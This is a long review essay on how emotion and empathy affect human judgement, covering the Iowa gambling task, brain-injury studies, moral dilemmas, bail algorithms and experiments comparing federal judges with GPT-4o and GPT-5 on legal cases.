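Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that healthy players knew more than Bechara's team had realised. The team had asked only open-ended questions about what players knew and felt. In 2004 Maia and McClelland put the same questions to 20 players and asked another 20 to rate each deck and estimate its average win or loss. The second group knew early in the game which decks were good, and their choices matched what they knew. If a player can say that deck B loses money, that knowledge is enough to explain why she avoids it, without a hidden bodily signal. Maia and McClelland claimed only to have shown that healthy players' behaviour in the game has a simpler explanation, not to have refuted Damasio. Bechara and his colleagues replied that emotion can guide conscious choices as well as unconscious ones.

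Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that players showed less foresight than either side had assumed. Players who were asked the original questions drew from deck B 27 times on average but from deck A only 14.4 times, although the two decks lose money equally fast. They drew from the good decks 58.6 times out of 100, which would earn about $430 at the decks' average rates. Players who answered the detailed questions drew from the good decks 63.55 times, not significantly more. People seem to avoid decks that lose often and tolerate one that loses rarely but heavily. Chiu and Lin had already found this in 48 students, using a version of the task with roughly doubled stakes. The students chose decks that won often, and whether a deck made money in the long run had no detectable effect on their choices, even when they played a second time. Healthy players are therefore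 a fairly low standard for judging the patients.

The evidence from skin responses is also weaker than the original experiments suggested. Simonovic and colleagues pooled results from healthy players. Across 15 studies and 1,147 people, those with stronger responses before drawing a card tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.22. Across eight studies and 678 people, responses were larger before bad decks than before good ones, but the correlation was only 0.10. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that the two variables have in common, about 5% and 1%.

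The second result matters more to Damasio's hypothesis, because a signal that is equally strong before every deck can't help anyone avoid the bad ones. The evidence for it is also weaker than for the first. Two experiments with only 12 players each found correlations above 0.7, but most of the others found little or nothing. The pattern suggests that some studies with null results were never published. In one null study that was published, players learned to choose well after about 40 cards without developing the skin response at all.

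The evidence that frontal patients play badly is much stronger than the evidence for why they do. Schneider and Koenigs describe several other problems that could explain it. These patients are less consistent even in simple preferences: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z may not choose X over Z. They keep choosing a food after eating their fill of it. They are also slow to switch when a winning option starts to lose, which is a serious handicap in a game where the first eight cards of deck B all win. It is also unclear how much less they feel. Some researchers found that they report less regret over a losing gamble, while others found normal regret, perhaps because the damage in their patients did not extend into a neighbouring region.

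The *hippocampus* is a structure that people need for remembering events and picturing scenes. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reports that patients with damage to it also fail to learn which decks are good, although their skin responds strongly before they draw. A bodily response is evidently not enough to guide people's choices if they can't remember what it is about.

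In *Study suggests that prefrontal cortex damage can have a paradoxical effect*, Dolan (2021) reports evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to some cognitive biases, so damage to it may make certain choices more rational. But it may also strengthen at least one bias. Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will gamble to escape a sure loss, and Schneider and Koenigs cite a study in which frontal patients showed this bias more strongly than other people.

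### Harming one person to save several

The card game concerns a player's own money, but Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested judgements about other people in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They recruited six patients with frontal damage, twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. All six patients with frontal damage had abnormal skin responses to disturbing pictures. From interviews and relatives' reports, a psychologist rated their loss of empathy as severe in five cases and moderate in the sixth.

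Every participant answered questions about 50 short scenarios. Eighteen involved no moral issue, and eleven involved "impersonal" acts, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 involved "personal" acts, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Researchers call an answer *utilitarian* if it approves of harming one person to save more people.

The groups did not differ on the first two kinds of scenario. In eight of the personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly everyone in the comparison groups rejected the action, and the frontal patients rejected it too. The groups differed on the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The frontal patients approved of these actions 70.5% of the time, and their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times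 those of the group with other brain damage.

So the patients could still tell right from wrong in straightforward cases. Koenigs and colleagues suggest they were relying on rules they still knew, roughly "don't hurt people" and "save as many as possible", and that they chose to save more people when the two rules conflicted and the harm didn't seem repugnant to them. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reviews skin measurements that fit this explanation. In healthy people, a stronger skin response to such dilemmas goes with less willingness to approve the harm, and frontal patients show no such response before they approve it.

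But frontal patients may not lack affective empathy. According to McCormick and colleagues' 2018 review, they judge an act mostly by its outcome and neglect what the person intended, which would distort their view of a failed poisoning or an innocent accident. They are also poor at noticing when a speaker has unintentionally said something tactless. These look like failures of cognitive empathy, and McCormick and colleagues add that such patients may still catch other people's emotions normally. That doesn't fit easily with the 2007 ratings of severely reduced empathy, so it is hard to say which part of empathy the injury removes.

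### Low concern without an injury

Questionnaires can separate the parts of empathy more cleanly, and in far more people. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 1,339 volunteers the bridge dilemma and a version that only requires flipping a switch. About 16% would push the man. These people averaged 20.5 on a scale of empathic concern that runs up to 28, while those who would not push averaged 24.4. The two groups' averages for perspective taking, a form of cognitive empathy, were almost the same, at 20.4 and 20.8. A second experiment with 896 people and two new dilemmas gave the same result.

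Gleichgerrcht and Young found that people who would push scored about half a standard deviation lower on concern for others than people who wouldn't. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten of the people who would push care more about others than the average person who wouldn't. People who refused even to flip the switch had no more concern than those who would flip it but not push. So the gap reflects unusually low concern among some people who would push, rather than unusually high concern among those who refuse.

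*Alexithymia* is a trait that makes it hard for people to identify and describe their own feelings. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, surveyed 331 Italian speakers and found that those with more alexithymia considered pushing the man more acceptable. Their lower empathic concern accounted for the link. These findings are correlations between questionnaire answers, but Patil and Silani also cite experiments in which researchers raised people's concern, for example by showing them photographs of the potential victims, and found them less willing to sacrifice anyone.

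Patil and Silani stress that people reach a utilitarian answer in two ways. Some give it because the victim's fate troubles them little, while others are troubled but reason their way past it. People with more working memory, for example, give more utilitarian answers, and people who have to answer quickly give fewer. We therefore can't tell from the answer "push him" whether a person lacks concern, and we couldn't tell from a machine's answer either. Nor is the answer evidence of bad judgement, since Bloom would say that a decision-maker who counts lives is doing what empathy makes difficult.

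### Too much alarm

By contrast, patients with damage to the hippocampus approve harm less often than healthy people. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the 2007 scenarios to five such patients and eleven healthy people. On the 13 difficult dilemmas, the patients approved the harm 33.8% of the time, against 65.0% for the healthy group. The patients mostly explained their decisions by gut feeling and seldom pictured the scene. The healthy people said that the idea of killing someone had horrified them too, but that they had then pictured the scene and thought about the people who would survive.

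McCormick and colleagues conclude that sound moral judgement combines an emotional response with an imagined future, and that an injury can remove either. This is plausible, but the skin measurements support it only in part. The patients responded more strongly than healthy people to every kind of scenario, including those with no moral issue, such as which path to take with a turnip harvester, so they may have found the whole session more stressful. Earlier work had also found reduced empathy in patients like these, and in the questionnaire studies people with less empathy approved of harm more, not less. The 2018 review cites another study with conflicting findings about these patients' moral judgement.

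The two groups of patients are also hard to compare because the healthy people in the two studies answered so differently. If the frontal patients approved 70.5% of the time and their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people, the healthy people in 2007 must have approved roughly a third of the time. The healthy people in 2016 approved 65% of the time on nearly identical scenarios, almost as often as the frontal patients had. With groups this small, ordinary differences between samples can be as large as the effect of an injury. Each set of patients did differ from its own comparison group, and other researchers have also found more utilitarian answers in frontal patients, but neither healthy group's percentage is a reliable estimate of the normal rate.

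### Refusing unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) notes that most people refuse offers of less than about a third of the total, even though any offer is better than nothing. The usual explanation is anger at unfair treatment. If frontal damage simply removed emotion, patients with such damage should accept these low offers.

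Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, had patients with this damage respond to 22 proposers, each offering a split of $10. The patients refused offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. Koenigs and Tranel conclude that the injury impairs the *control* of emotion. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, argue that the region also regulates emotion in moral judgement.

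Koenigs and colleagues had to reconcile this result with their findings on moral dilemmas. They suggest that frontal patients feel little for strangers in an imagined story but lose their temper when somebody treats them badly and real money is at stake. This agrees with what families report, since irritability is one of the most common changes after such an injury. However, an explanation that allows for both too little emotion and too much could fit almost any result.

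A model that separates the emotions makes the explanation easier to test. Suppose a player's satisfaction is their own payoff, minus α times the amount by which they are behind the other player, minus β times the amount by which they are ahead, where α represents something like envy and β something like guilt. Accepting $2 when the proposer keeps $8 is worth 2 − 6α, and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses whenever α is greater than one third. Guilt doesn't affect this choice, so a person could lose all sense of guilt and still refuse a mean offer out of envy or anger. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients* applied a model with separate terms for guilt and envy to six frontal patients and, as its title indicates, found less guilt. A selective loss like this would explain both the dilemmas and the refusals better than a general absence of emotion.

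### Psychopathy and the gap between judgement and conduct

Psychopathy involves shallow emotion, callousness, impulsiveness and irresponsibility. In the 1970s, two neurologists found the resemblance between psychopaths and patients with frontal-lobe damage so strong that they called the patients' condition "pseudopsychopathy". People who compare unfeeling machines to psychopaths, as Stewart does, tend to assume that psychopaths' moral judgement is badly impaired.

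The evidence Patil and Silani summarise shows a milder effect. Imprisoned psychopaths, and people outside prison with psychopathic traits, lean towards utilitarian answers in personal dilemmas, and people with such traits use fewer empathic terms to justify them. This shift appears in cases on which ordinary people disagree, and someone with plenty of concern can reach the same answers by careful thought, so it would be a poor guide to how a psychopath treats people. Similarly, patients with frontal damage can usually state the social rules they break.

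People may judge correctly but behave badly because good conduct also takes self-control, and psychopaths and patients with frontal damage both tend to be impulsive. Age at injury also matters. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that frontal damage before the age of 16 can interfere with the development of moral judgement and lead to severe antisocial behaviour. EVR, who was injured at 35, still knew right from wrong. Perhaps people need emotion more for learning morality than for applying what they have learned, but a few childhood cases are weak evidence for this.

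### From injured brains to other systems

Brain scans show which regions are active while somebody decides, but the activity could be a by-product. Injuries are better evidence that decisions depend on a region. If damage to one region impairs a kind of decision and damage to a different region doesn't, then human decisions of that kind depend on something the first region does. The frontal patients are good evidence that everyday human judgement depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Whether *emotion* is the reason is less certain, because the region also helps people compare values and imagine the future. Tumours and burst blood vessels can also damage neighbouring regions and cut the connections to regions that they leave intact.

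People's dependence on emotion in making decisions doesn't imply that anything else would have to work the same way, although Damasio has since proposed machines with feelings. Suppose a short program played the card game by drawing ten cards from each deck, averaging the results and then drawing only from the decks that made money. On the 40-card decks that Chiu and Lin reproduce, it would finish 100 cards with a profit of $1,500, more than three times the roughly $430 that typical healthy players would make. It would do this without any bodily response such as sweating, and we can't learn anything about the program from an injury that ruins a person's play.

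The program can do this only because the game keeps offering the same four decks, gives each result immediately, and measures every result in dollars. EVR had to choose a business venture and a wife. He could not try many of each and average the results, and by the time he learned how his choices had turned out, he had lost his savings. A system in his position would need to apply experience from loosely similar cases and rule out disastrous options early. If Damasio is right, emotion does this for people, but studying the patients' injuries cannot show whether anything else could.

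## Experiments on how people use empathy and handle uncertainty

An injury can only take a capacity away, but experimenters working with healthy people can increase or reduce empathy by changing an instruction. They can also tell one group the odds and withhold them from another. Some of these tasks have a correct answer, or at least a fair one, so experimenters can test whether the capacity helps people reach it.

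### Moving one child up a waiting list

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues played volunteers an interview with Sheri Summers, a brave ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness. The volunteers did not know that Sheri and the charity supposedly helping her were invented. Before the interview, the experimenters asked some volunteers to stay objective and detached, and others to imagine how Sheri felt and how the illness had affected her life. Afterwards, each volunteer could move her up the waiting list for a treatment that would improve her life but not save it, ahead of children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill.

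Batson and colleagues published the experiment in 1995 as *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*. *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* (Peterson, 2017) reports that 73% of those who had imagined her feelings moved her up. Only about a third of those who had stayed detached did so, according to Bloom's account, quoted in Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016).

The volunteers who favoured Sheri may well have known that it was unfair. In a companion experiment, Batson's team had people assign tasks to others. Those who favoured a person they empathised with agreed with the other participants that doing so was less fair and less moral. Empathy seems to have outweighed their sense of fairness without weakening it.

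It is less clear which part of empathy did this. The volunteers were instructed to use cognitive empathy, but they then rated how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt, which is closer to empathic concern. Nobody measured whether they shared Sheri's feelings. Peterson points out that the result is awkward for the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who argues against empathy but approves of sympathy and compassion. It is also awkward for Bloom, although he can reply that the reasoned compassion he favours would extend to the other children on the list. But the volunteers had not heard from those children, and people probably usually feel compassion for somebody they have just listened to.

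Besides detachment, another remedy is to hear from more than one person. *Balancing Emotional Scales*, by Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki, tested this with 183 mock jurors, who all read a police report about a man guilty of burgling a car and assaulting its owner. Jurors who read only the report recommended an average of 4.2 years in prison. The average was 6.3 years among those who also read the victim's description of his fear, 2.4 among those who also read the defendant's expression of remorse, and 3.2 among those who read both statements. Jurors who read only the report already felt for the victim and tended to rate the defendant as less than fully human. Reading both statements led jurors to empathise with both men.

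This starting sympathy for victims may explain a surprising result from real courts. American states began at different times to allow victims to describe the effects of a crime at sentencing, so Kahhale and colleagues could compare sentences before and after each change. They found no significant difference in 918,152 records of robbery, rape and assault from 21 states. However, the records don't include whether a victim spoke in a particular case, so an effect in the cases where one did could be hard to detect. The experiment suggests that a juror who has read only the facts is not neutral, and that trying to ignore emotion may leave the original sympathy in place. It does not show that 3.2 years is a better sentence than 4.2.

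### One face or many

If empathy works like a spotlight, people should give more to one child they can picture than to thousands they can't, a pattern psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Half the letters had a photograph and short description of a little girl, and the rest gave statistics about hunger in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 when the letter described the girl and $1.17 when it gave statistics.

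Some participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. This cut donations to the girl to $1.36 but left donations to the statistical victims almost unchanged, at $1.26. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous. This suggests that people who set aside their sympathy for one child may not redirect the money to where it does most good.

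The sympathy explanation was never very well supported. People who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. However, their feelings correlated somewhat more strongly with their donations (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups).

Later estimates of the effect are close to zero. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered, which explains 0.25% of the variation. They found the effect reliable mainly for single victims, or in particular circumstances such as a request for money or a photograph of a child in poverty. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed these studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated the correlation at 0.002.

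Maier and colleagues also tried to replicate the original experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. Partial eta squared measures the share of variation in donations that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors. For identifying the victim, Small and colleagues had found a value of 0.06, while the replication found 0.000, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.003.

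Critics of empathy should probably stop relying on this effect. Its failure doesn't refute Batson's result, because his volunteers were explicitly told to empathise and could help Sheri only at other children's expense. But his sample was fairly small and consisted of American undergraduates, so the 73% figure may not hold for people in general.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody will reveal. Somebody draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. Daniel Ellsberg asked in 1961 how people would choose between bets A and B, and then between C and D:

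| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

The usual choices are A and D, the two bets with known odds. Each seems sensible, but no single probability for black can justify both. Call that probability *b*. Anyone who picks A over B because it is likelier to win must think that

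1/3 > *b*.

The chance of yellow is 2/3 − *b*, so bet C wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 − *b*, or 1 − *b*. Picking D over C then requires

2/3 > 1 − *b*, which means *b* > 1/3.

The person would have to believe that black is both less and more likely than red. How much they value money makes no difference, because the prize is the same in every bet. C and D are A and B with yellow added as a winning colour, and adding the same colour to both bets should not reverse anyone's preference between them.

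Some theorists regard the usual choices as a mistake, and Howard Raiffa gave an argument for this view. Suppose a player may bet on either black or yellow. If she tosses a fair coin to pick the colour, her chance of winning is ½*b* + ½(2/3 − *b*), which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Since she can get these known odds by tossing a coin, she would be foolish to pay extra for a bet on red. Raiffa's argument doesn't work when somebody else has fixed the colour. A player who must bet on black may reasonably wonder who filled the urn, and in ordinary life the person offering a bet often knows more about it than the person accepting.

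Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, examined whether people choose more erratically when they don't know the odds, using data from 154 people who had each made 50 investment decisions. In each round, a person divided a budget among three assets whose prices varied, only one of which would pay out. The second asset had a one-in-three chance of paying out, and the first and third shared the remaining two-thirds in an unknown proportion, like the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn. Another 168 people made the same kind of decisions knowing that each asset had a one-in-three chance.

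The researchers tested how closely each person's decisions fitted *expected utility*, the standard theory in which people weight the value of every possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The two groups' decisions fitted the theory about equally well. The groups also did about equally well on a more basic test of consistency, which measured how much people's budgets would have to shrink before their choices stopped contradicting one another. The median reduction was 3.6% without the odds and 3.2% with them.

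Neither group was perfect. None of the 154 people fitted expected utility exactly, and many reduced their exposure to the unknown odds by buying similar amounts of the first and third assets. Dembo and colleagues compared their choices with those of simulated investors who made random errors, and found that errors alone could not account for the pattern. One model that allows for it gives a portfolio the value

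(2/3)α·*u*(worse) + (1/3)·*u*(known) + (2/3)(1 − α)·*u*(better).

Here *u* is how much a payoff is worth to the person, "known" is the payoff from the asset with known odds, and "worse" and "better" are the lower and higher payoffs from the other two. If α is ½, the person treats all three assets as equally likely to pay. If α is higher, they lean towards expecting the worse result.

The same formula resolves Ellsberg's paradox. Suppose the prize is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and α is 0.55. The bet on black is then worth 2/3 × 0.45, or 0.30, which is less than the 0.33 for red. The bet on red or yellow is worth 0.33 + 0.30, or 0.63, which is less than the 0.67 for black or yellow. Mild caution therefore explains both usual choices. The best-fitting α was slightly above ½ on average, although a model with fixed, equal probabilities gave the better fit for about as many people as this one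 did.

People do seem to have a fairly settled way of acting when they don't know the odds, as assumed in the claim about human judgement. In this experiment, it amounts to a small adjustment that a programmer could write in one line. Participants were also told exactly what they did not know, so they did not have to do the harder job of noticing it themselves.

### Leaving things alone

People often default to doing nothing, which can cause more harm than acting. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. People gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child. If only the child's survival matters, any rate below 10 in 10,000 is an improvement. Many people set a much lower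 limit, about 5 on average. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and so would accept 4 extra deaths per 10,000. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, the tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from failing to act.

People were more reluctant to vaccinate when the experimenters added that the vaccine was dangerous only to children in a certain risk group and that no test could identify those children, even though the overall death rate had not changed. Checking whether one's child is in a risk group before acting is normally a good habit. Nobody could check in this case, but people were still more hesitant because the information was missing.

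Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb objected in 2003 that experiments like this had not shown that a general reluctance to vaccinate exists, or that it would be a bias. A parent might expect to feel far more regret over a death they had caused, and that regret would be real. But this justifies the parent's choice by counting the parent's feelings, and an unvaccinated child still faces the higher risk.

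The *status quo effect* is people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already in place. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and could confirm or change their status as organ donors. When the state's default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to be donors.

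Changing the default took one click, so effort is unlikely to explain the difference. People may have read the default as a recommendation, or may not have wanted to make a decision about their own death. The third group's answers suggest that a default of "no" kept many willing people from donating. Following a default is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty if whoever set it knew what they were doing, but these participants had no reason to think so.

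### Simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that research of this kind makes people look worse than they are. In his view, the standard theory suits "small worlds" such as roulette, where one can list every outcome and its probability. Most real decisions don't allow this, and he argues, partly on mathematical grounds, that a simple rule that ignores much of the information can then do better than a method that tries to use all of it.

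When somebody uses past cases to predict new ones, the average squared error has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is the error from using a method too crude to capture the real pattern. *Variance* is the error from fitting accidents of the particular cases observed. Noise is whatever nobody could predict. A complicated method usually has little bias, but with few past cases it has a lot of variance, because it must estimate many quantities from little evidence. A simple rule has more bias but less variance.

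One such rule is *take-the-best*. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, perhaps whether a city is the national capital. If only one city is, they choose it and stop. If the clue doesn't separate the cities, they try the next most reliable one. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 data sets in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999). Regression was correct more often on the cases used to set up each method (77% against 75%), but take-the-best was correct more often on new cases (71% against 68%).

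*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 sophisticated ways of choosing an investment portfolio with dividing the money equally. None was consistently better. The paper calculated that, with 25 assets, the textbook method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division. Few investors have records that long, and markets would have changed over that time.

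This is a good defence of human rules of thumb, but a poor argument that machines can't do the same. Take-the-best is already an algorithm, and engineers have their own ways to stop a complicated method from fitting noise in the data. If people have an advantage, it lies in recognising which rule suits the situation. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto found in 2006 that people can learn this when they receive feedback on each choice. This suggests that people can learn it in ordinary life, where feedback is plentiful, but gives less reason to think they can do so in the unprecedented cases for which they claim to need judgement.

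### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl examined whether experienced professionals such as doctors and parole officers predict well. He collected up to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The outcomes included success in training and whether a prisoner would offend again. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

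*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies and also found formulas more accurate than experts, by about 10% on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, there was little difference between them. Greater experience did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

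This last finding is a problem for anyone who thinks, like Chief Justice Roberts, that a good judge learns a lot by watching somebody speak. It doesn't quite refute Halpern, because the studies compared ways of *combining* information that a person had often gathered. Halpern's patient mentions her father's tumour only because the doctor asks the right question, and a formula could make good use of her answer without being able to obtain it.

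Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for letting an expert overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with 90%. The example illustrates the strong form of the claim about human judgement, since the broken leg is rare, decisive and absent from the formula. Experts would beat the formula if they overruled it only when something really had changed, but in practice most of them see such exceptions too often, correct the formula when they shouldn't, and do worse than it does.

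### Which defendants to release

Bail decisions provide a much larger test than the older studies. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and state law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the defendant's record and current charge. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

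Researchers can see whether a defendant returned to court only if a judge released them. This is the *selective-labels problem*. Suppose two young men have identical files, but one mutters to the judge that he is leaving town. She jails him and releases the other, who returns to court. An algorithm trained on the released men will predict that people with such files are safe to release, so it will seem that she jailed the first man for no reason. The data don't include what he told her, and because he was in jail, researchers can't observe whether he would have returned.

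Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and simulated having the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. Everyone the algorithm left free had actually been released, so the researchers knew how those people had behaved. They missed fewer court dates than the people whom the stricter judges released. The method assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at noticing what the files omit.

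In a simulation of the whole policy, the algorithm could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances. The second option would keep thousands of people out of jail, a benefit one might have hoped for from a more empathic judge.

In the judges' defence, they may have been trying to do more than prevent missed appearances. A judge may release a riskier defendant because she has small children and would lose her job, or detain a safer one whom he thinks violent. A formula that leaves out those aims will always look better on the outcome it was designed to predict. The same defence can be made wherever experts have several aims, as a doctor does in treating a patient who values time at home. The researchers found that the algorithm could also reduce arrests for violent crime and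 the proportion of black and Hispanic defendants in jail. But they had no record of which defendants had children at home, so they could not test whether judges were being merciful in ways that a fair-minded person would approve of.

The researchers built a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the files alone. Releasing defendants according to these predictions gave better results than the judges' actual decisions, which is hard to explain by mercy. Whatever the judges responded to beyond the files, perhaps a defendant's manner or their own mood, seems on average to have made their predictions worse.

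## Legal and medical dilemmas put to both people and language models

Nobody could tell from New York's bail records what the judges were responding to beyond the files. Researchers can get closer to an answer with an experiment in which they write a case, change one detail and give the versions to different judges. They can then give the same versions to a language model and see whether the detail affects its ruling too.

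### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 31 US federal judges decide an appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant wanted a war-crimes conviction overturned. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, though the difference had no legal bearing on the appeal. An earlier ruling, which was a fairly weak precedent, either supported the conviction or counted against it. Each judge saw one of the four versions, and a judge's ruling should depend on what guides them:

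| Defendant | Precedent | Judge guided only by precedent | Judge guided only by sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Supports the conviction | Affirms | Overturns |
| Sympathetic | Counts against it | Overturns | Overturns |
| Unsympathetic | Supports the conviction | Affirms | Affirms |
| Unsympathetic | Counts against it | Overturns | Affirms |

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they affirmed one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

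Only about 15 judges saw each defendant, so the 45-point gap has a margin of error of up to about 35 points either way. An experiment this small could also have missed a moderate effect of precedent. But Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same case, unlike the judges, followed the precedent and were not swayed by the defendant.

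### The same appeal before GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) put the case to GPT-4o, which, like the students, followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Tech.co's *Study*, a news summary, gives rough figures of over 90% agreement with precedent for GPT-4o and 85% for the students.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a human judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in other prompts, told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, concludes that this formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. Failed prompts can't establish that, because further training can also change a model's behaviour,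 and it did so a good deal in the kidney experiments described below.

GPT-4o made the same mistake as the law professors when it predicted that a panel of judges would follow precedent. Posner suggested a reason that could explain both errors in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to what really influenced the judges. The 2016 experiment fits this well, because anyone who learned only from the judges' written reasons would conclude that the defendant's character made no difference.

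GPT-4o's rulings are poor evidence that it lacked empathy, because a person deeply concerned for the defendant might rule the same way if they believed such concern should not affect an appeal. Developers also train models to treat people evenly, which may be why ChatGPT refused to favour the person it was sympathising with in the informal trials by Inzlicht and his colleagues.

### A car accident

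Sympathy doesn't always sway judges. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case in which either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. Which party was more sympathetic had no detectable effect on the rulings. The experiment had twice as many judges as the first.

The legal question was which state's law applied, which could limit the damages. The accident had happened in one state, the parties lived in another, and the case was before a court in a third. Some judges had to follow a traditional rule that applies the law of the place of the accident. Others had to follow a modern standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann reported in a 2021 version of the paper that many judges awarded full compensation even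 where the law seemed to require a cap. In a 2023 summary, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the traditional rule instead.

Posner and Saran reran this case too, using GPT-5 (released in August 2025), in their 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism*. They reported that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. In his lecture, Posner described the AI as completely consistent and free of mistakes, and said that some of the judges had made factual or legal errors.

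The judges could have scored 52% without guessing. If the law required a cap in half the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right half the time. Spamann and Klerman found that the judges leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff, whichever party was more sympathetic, so some of the departures from the law may reflect a view that injured people should be paid in full. Either way, we can learn little from the comparison about empathy for a particular person, since the judges showed no sign of it in this case.

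Other experiments have found that sympathy affects rulings. Researchers writing in Reason describe one in which judges considered a city jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate. They were more likely to find it unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when the plaintiff was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would cover all inmates. In another, judges were more willing to admit drug evidence when the police search had found several bags of heroin than when it had found two marijuana cigarettes, even though what a search finds doesn't affect whether it was lawful.

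### Error or wisdom

Posner and Saran side with the human judges, arguing that people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote this argument in the August 2025 *ABI Journal*. Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decides as students do, and nobody thinks students make better judges.

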